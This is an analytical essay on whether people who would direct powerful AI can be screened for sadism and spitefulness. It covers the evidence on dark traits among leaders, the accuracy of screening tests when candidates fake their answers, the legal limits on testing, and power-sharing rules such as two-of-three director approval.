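Many people suspected Hitler, Mao and Stalin of malevolence early on. But this was not common knowledge, so those who suspected it could not count on others to agree. Anyone who spoke up risked reprisals, and supporters could dismiss the accusation as slander. Althaus and Baumann argue that a valid and widely trusted test would have given everyone the same evidence and made it much harder for such men to gain power.

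This would work only if people trusted the test and minded if a leader failed it. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that some voters may want a ruthless leader. The arithmetic below also suggests that even a fairly accurate test would be wrong about most of the people who fail it, so a leader's admirers could easily dismiss the result.

### Do cruel people gain power more often?

Screening is more urgent if cruel people are over-represented among the powerful. The best evidence concerns psychopathy. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples and found only a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader, which was largely absent in women. The researchers conclude that concern about psychopathic leaders "may be overblown". In an article for SPSP, Landay and Harms add that organizations still fail to screen out such people,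 at least among men, and call this a real concern.

Even a weak correlation between sadism and success in gaining power can make dangerously sadistic people more common among the most powerful. Suppose 3 percent of people are dangerously sadistic, sadism correlates at .10 with success in gaining power, and both follow a bell curve. Among the most powerful 1 percent of people, about 5 percent would then be dangerously sadistic, and among the most powerful 0.01 percent, about 7 percent would be. But the .10 is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the correlation for sadism or spitefulness. Spiteful people might even be worse than average at gaining power, since they give up their own advantages to hurt others.

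The meta-analysis *Narcissism and Leadership* finds that narcissists also become leaders more often, but their extraversion can explain this. A hiring panel that likes outgoing candidates may therefore favor narcissists without valuing their self-importance. That preference would not obviously help a quiet sadist.

Data on politicians look more worrying at first. Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022), in *Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?*, surveyed 1,632 candidates in six German state elections. The candidates averaged 2.50 on the six-item questionnaire for politicians, which runs from 1 to 5. German students scored 0.5 to 0.7 points lower on three questionnaires measuring the Dark Factor.

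However, the politicians and students answered different questions. Maier and colleagues kept the politicians' items mild and included none on sadism. Even a kind politician might agree with one of the items, that people should hide some things to protect their reputation. The gap between the two groups may therefore come mostly from the wording.

The same survey also found no evidence that candidates with higher scores on dark traits were more likely to win. Elected candidates scored slightly lower than the others, but the difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for basic personality traits. Incumbents scored about the same as challengers, although incumbents were less likely to take part.

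German state elections may be a poor guide to how people come to power elsewhere. Althaus and Baumann consider it plausible that revolutions and political instability favor malevolent leaders, and that democracies tend to select more trustworthy ones, citing one earlier publication for each idea. Their list of malevolent dictators shows that such people can gain power, but not how often they do compared with kinder people. They also name leaders in autocratic systems who seemed more benevolent, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew. There seem to be no data on the leaders of AI companies.

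There is a case for screening even if people high in the trait aren't over-represented among the powerful. If 3 percent of people have a dangerous level of the trait and 20 people get great power over AI, the chance that at least one of them has it is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 percent.

### What it means to fail the test

Suppose Ruth is a candidate to run an AI company and fails a test for sadism. The chance that she is sadistic is the test's positive predictive value, which depends on three numbers. The base rate *b* is the share of candidates who are sadistic. The sensitivity *s* is the share of sadistic candidates who fail the test, and the specificity *p* is the share of the other candidates who pass it.

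positive predictive value = *b* × *s* / [*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*)]

Suppose 300 of 10,000 candidates, or 3 percent, are sadistic. If a screening test has a sensitivity of 80 percent, 240 of them fail it. If its specificity is 90 percent, 970 of the other 9,700 candidates also fail. Only 240 of the 1,210 people who fail are sadistic, or about 20 percent, so a candidate who fails is probably not sadistic.

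These assumptions are generous. If test scores and the trait both followed a bell curve, they would have to correlate at about .77 to reach this accuracy. A test that correlated at .30 with cruel conduct, and flagged the same share of innocent people, would catch only a little over a quarter of the cruelest 3 percent.

Now suppose that 70 percent of the 240 sadistic candidates the test would have caught fake their answers well enough to pass. Only 72 of the 300 sadistic candidates then fail, so the sensitivity drops to 24 percent. If 970 candidates who are not sadistic still fail, the positive predictive value drops to 72/1,042, or about 7 percent.

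Candidates who aren't sadistic may also fake their answers, since anyone who wants the job has a reason to look kind. If 70 percent of the 970 also changed their answers and passed, the positive predictive value would return to 20 percent. An employer who checked only the people who failed would think the test worked as well as before, but it would still miss three-quarters of the sadistic candidates.

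### What it means to pass

Of 10,000 candidates, 3 percent are sadistic. If everyone answers honestly, 60 sadistic candidates and 8,730 others pass, so a pass lowers the chance that a candidate is sadistic from 3 percent to 0.7 percent. If 70 percent of those who would have been caught fake successfully, 228 sadistic candidates pass, and a pass lowers the chance only to 2.5 percent. An employer who treated that pass as proof of good character would be worse off than one who gave no test and stayed alert.

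The table shows how the results depend on the base rate. Sensitivity starts at 80 percent and specificity at 90 percent. In the last two columns, only sadistic candidates fake.

| Base rate | Sadistic if failed, all honest | Sadistic if passed, all honest | Sadistic if failed, 70% fake | Sadistic if passed, 70% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 3% | 20% | 0.7% | 7% | 2.5% |
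| 10% | 47% | 2.4% | 21% | 8.6% |

When sadism or spitefulness is more common among the people tested, someone who fails the test is more likely to have the trait, but so is someone who passes. An employer could raise this base rate by testing only people who have drawn credible complaints from former colleagues, though this would miss anyone whose victims are afraid to speak.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. If the 1,210 people who answered honestly and failed the first test take another equally accurate one, 192 sadistic candidates and 97 others fail again, and the positive predictive value rises to 66 percent. But 108 of the 300 sadistic candidates have passed at least one test. The errors also may not be independent. If half the non-sadistic people who failed the first test also failed the second, perhaps because they are unusually frank about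 their faults, the positive predictive value would be 28 percent.

The test that is harder to fake should come first, and a good questionnaire score should not cancel a bad result on it. If an employer saved money by giving everyone a questionnaire and then giving an expensive physiological test only to those who failed, people who successfully faked the questionnaire would never take the second test.

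### Is a 7 percent chance enough to reject someone?

An employer may reasonably worry about a 7 percent chance of giving an extremely powerful job to a sadist. A 7 percent chance of guilt would be far too low to convict someone in a criminal trial, but rejecting a candidate is not a punishment for a crime.

Let *L* be the loss from turning away a good candidate, including the injustice to her, and let *H* be the expected harm from appointing a sadist. If the chance that Ruth is sadistic is *P*, the employer should reject her when

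*P* × *H* > (1 − *P*) × *L*.

At 20 percent, this is true if *H* is more than four times *L*. With faking, it is true for people who fail if *H* is more than about 13 times *L*, and for people who pass if *H* is more than about 38 times *L*. So if the harm would be 100 times the loss of a good candidate, the rule rejects everyone, and supporters of screening fear catastrophes much worse than that. In that case the employer should change the job so that a sadist in it could do less harm.

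If the company must appoint someone and can't change the job, even a weak test could help it choose between two equally good candidates, since 2.5 percent is a smaller risk than 7. The improvement is small, and it disappears if the more dangerous candidate is the better liar.

### When to test

An AI company could test people when it hires them. Rejecting an applicant is easier than dismissing an employee later, and applicants expect some scrutiny. But most new employees will never direct anything powerful. In a group of 1,000 recruits, the honest version of the test would wrongly flag about 97 people, while the 30 sadistic ones might be years away from a job where their sadism mattered. Ruth's score from the day she was hired might also be out of date by the time she became a director.

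Testing before a promotion has clearer advantages. The company could limit it to, say, 50 jobs whose holders can change how a model is trained or copy its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. It would then wrongly flag about five people, few enough to investigate each properly. By this stage, Ruth's former subordinates can describe how she treated them. The company could also use a high score as a reason to look for complaints it had missed, and base the decision on what it found rather than on the score.

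A board of directors could require regular reviews of a chief executive, including confidential interviews with people who have left the company. But board members may owe their seats to the chief executive, which would make the review less independent, and they may lack the power to act on what they find. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. That dispute wasn't about cruelty, but a board that dismissed a popular leader over a personality test could expect at least as much resistance.

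Security clearances show how much intrusion people will accept when the stakes are high. Althaus and Baumann note that a top-secret clearance can involve interviews with former spouses and neighbors, a review of psychiatric records and sometimes a polygraph. Under the American guidelines, manipulative, exploitative or violent behavior can count against an applicant, but the guidelines, like New Zealand's rules, are not designed to find sadists.

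Clearances also don't cover the people at the very top. The American military checks that people who handle nuclear weapons are reliable, including psychologically fit, but it doesn't check the president, who can order the weapons' use. Similarly, no board can force a founder who controls most of a company's votes to take a test, or remove them for failing one.

People who might direct powerful AI could be screened only if they volunteered. In theory, social pressure could persuade them to. If kind candidates take the test and publish their results, voters or investors may start to wonder about those who refuse. But this requires a test that sadistic people are much less likely to pass than others. With the faking assumed above, 90 percent of innocent candidates and 76 percent of sadistic ones pass, so a sadist who is confident of passing has good reason to volunteer, since a published pass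 would make her look trustworthy. Social pressure can also fail. American presidential candidates had customarily published their tax returns for decades, but Donald Trump declined to in 2016 and won.

### Does anyone screen for these traits now?

As of October 2026, no AI company or government seems to have said publicly that it tests its leaders for sadism or spitefulness, though some may do so privately. The closest thing to an official test is the set of Dark Tetrad scales that Drasgow and colleagues developed for the US Air Force, but those were research forms, and the forced-choice sadism scale had very poor reliability.

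Employers also have reasons to screen that are unrelated to AI. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a meta-analysis in which more psychopathic people did their tasks less well and behaved more harmfully at work. Yet Althaus and Baumann suggest several reasons for the lack of interest in screening: a good test would be difficult and expensive to develop, most people overestimate their ability to spot malevolence, and a company may benefit from a ruthless negotiator. Such a company might not want to know the result of a test it would have to pay for.

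### Hard-to-fake tests may be too noisy

Psychologists have worked on the problem of faking for decades, so they probably haven't missed an easy solution. Measures that are harder to fake also tend to be noisier. An employer can therefore learn more about most people from a questionnaire score with a predictable bias than from a physiological measure that is hard to influence but barely related to cruelty. Reducing the noise might require very intrusive methods, such as collecting everything a candidate has ever written online.

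Supporters of screening can reply that the test need not be cheap or widely used. A government might justify spending a million dollars on examining each of 20 candidates for the most dangerous jobs, which could pay for repeated measurements, covert tests and long interviews with former colleagues. But the spending wouldn't establish that the tests are valid, because researchers would have to test many people and see what they later did with power. Since few people hold the most powerful jobs, researchers would have to rely on results from lesser jobs, where cruelty may look different.

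### False accusations and political misuse

Most people who failed the test would be wrongly flagged, and a leaked result could ruin them. A claim about what someone privately enjoys is harder to disprove than an accusation of bullying, where the accused can call witnesses. Employers should keep results confidential, never treat a score as a diagnosis, and let people who fail see the evidence and request an independent second examination.

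Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths. Soviet psychiatrists did something similar when they diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and confined them to hospitals. A more accurate test wouldn't prevent this, because a government could still lie about the results. Forged results would also be more useful to a government if the public trusted the test more.

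An independent body could run the tests, with observers from rival parties or companies. That would protect candidates in countries with strong courts and a free press, where a cruel leader can do the least damage. In a dictatorship, the leader most needs testing but would control the testers.

### What the law allows

Since 1988, American law has barred most private employers from using polygraphs on job applicants, although government agencies can still use them. The Americans with Disabilities Act also bars employers from giving medical examinations before making a conditional job offer.

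A questionnaire about ordinary personality traits usually doesn't count as a medical examination, but a clinical one can. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled against a company that had used the MMPI, a questionnaire designed partly to detect mental illness, to choose managers. A brain scan or startle test would probably count as medical too, because regulators consider whether a test measures physiological responses and uses medical equipment. An employer could still give such a test after a conditional job offer if everyone entering the same kind of job took it. If the test screened out someone because of a disability, the employer would have to show that it was job-related and necessary.

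A cutoff could also lead to claims of sex discrimination, because men score higher on these traits. With a sex difference of 0.3 standard deviations, like the one Marcus and colleagues found for spitefulness, a cutoff that fails 10 percent of an evenly mixed group would fail about 13 percent of the men and 7 percent of the women. Under the traditional American rule of thumb, a ratio of pass rates below four-fifths is a warning sign. Here the ratio is .87/.93, or about .94, so this gap alone would probably not cause legal trouble.

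The European Union's AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants. A system that tracked Ruth's pupils for signs of pleasure while she looked at pictures of injuries would probably be banned.

An AI company might argue that the safety exception applies because it needs to keep sadists away from dangerous systems. Under the guidelines, the exception covers only the protection of life and health. Preventing mass deaths would seem to qualify in principle, but the link between measuring one candidate's pupils and preventing a future catastrophe is so indirect that a court might well reject the argument. The ban doesn't cover a paper questionnaire or an interview with former colleagues, because neither uses AI to read biometric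 data. If the company used AI to evaluate candidates in another way, the Act would generally treat the system as high-risk and impose further duties.

### Limiting power instead of testing character

Some critics would rather limit what any one person can do than screen people. Limits on power don't require anyone to identify sadists. They also protect against fanatical, careless or corrupt leaders, whom even a perfect test for sadism could miss. Althaus and Baumann accept much of this and suggest that many of the best political measures against malevolent leaders already exist, including democracy and the separation of powers.

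Suppose an AI company requires two of three directors to approve any major change to its most powerful model. If each director independently has a 3 percent chance of being sadistic, the chance that at least two are is 3 × .03² × .97 + .03³, or about 0.26 percent. That is less than a tenth of the 3 percent risk with a single director, which the easily faked test reduced only to 2.5 percent.

The voting rule matters as well. If all three directors had to approve, the chance that all were sadistic would be about 1 in 37,000. But any one of them could block a safety measure just to hurt a rival. If 3 percent of people were spiteful enough to do this, the chance of having at least one such director would be nearly 9 percent. Under the two-of-three rule, a lone spiteful director can neither force a decision through nor block one that both of the others support.

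These calculations assume that the directors are independent. If the founder chooses the other two and can dismiss them, their votes may add no protection. A director who can secretly copy the model or give it instructions can ignore the vote. To make the rule work, the company would need technical controls on access, records that no director can alter, and protection for employees who report violations.

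Screening could still help choose the people who run these controls, since a cruel leader would probably try to weaken the controls or put loyal supporters in charge of them. The company could accept more false alarms here than when choosing a chief executive, because it could give someone who failed the test a different job at similar pay.
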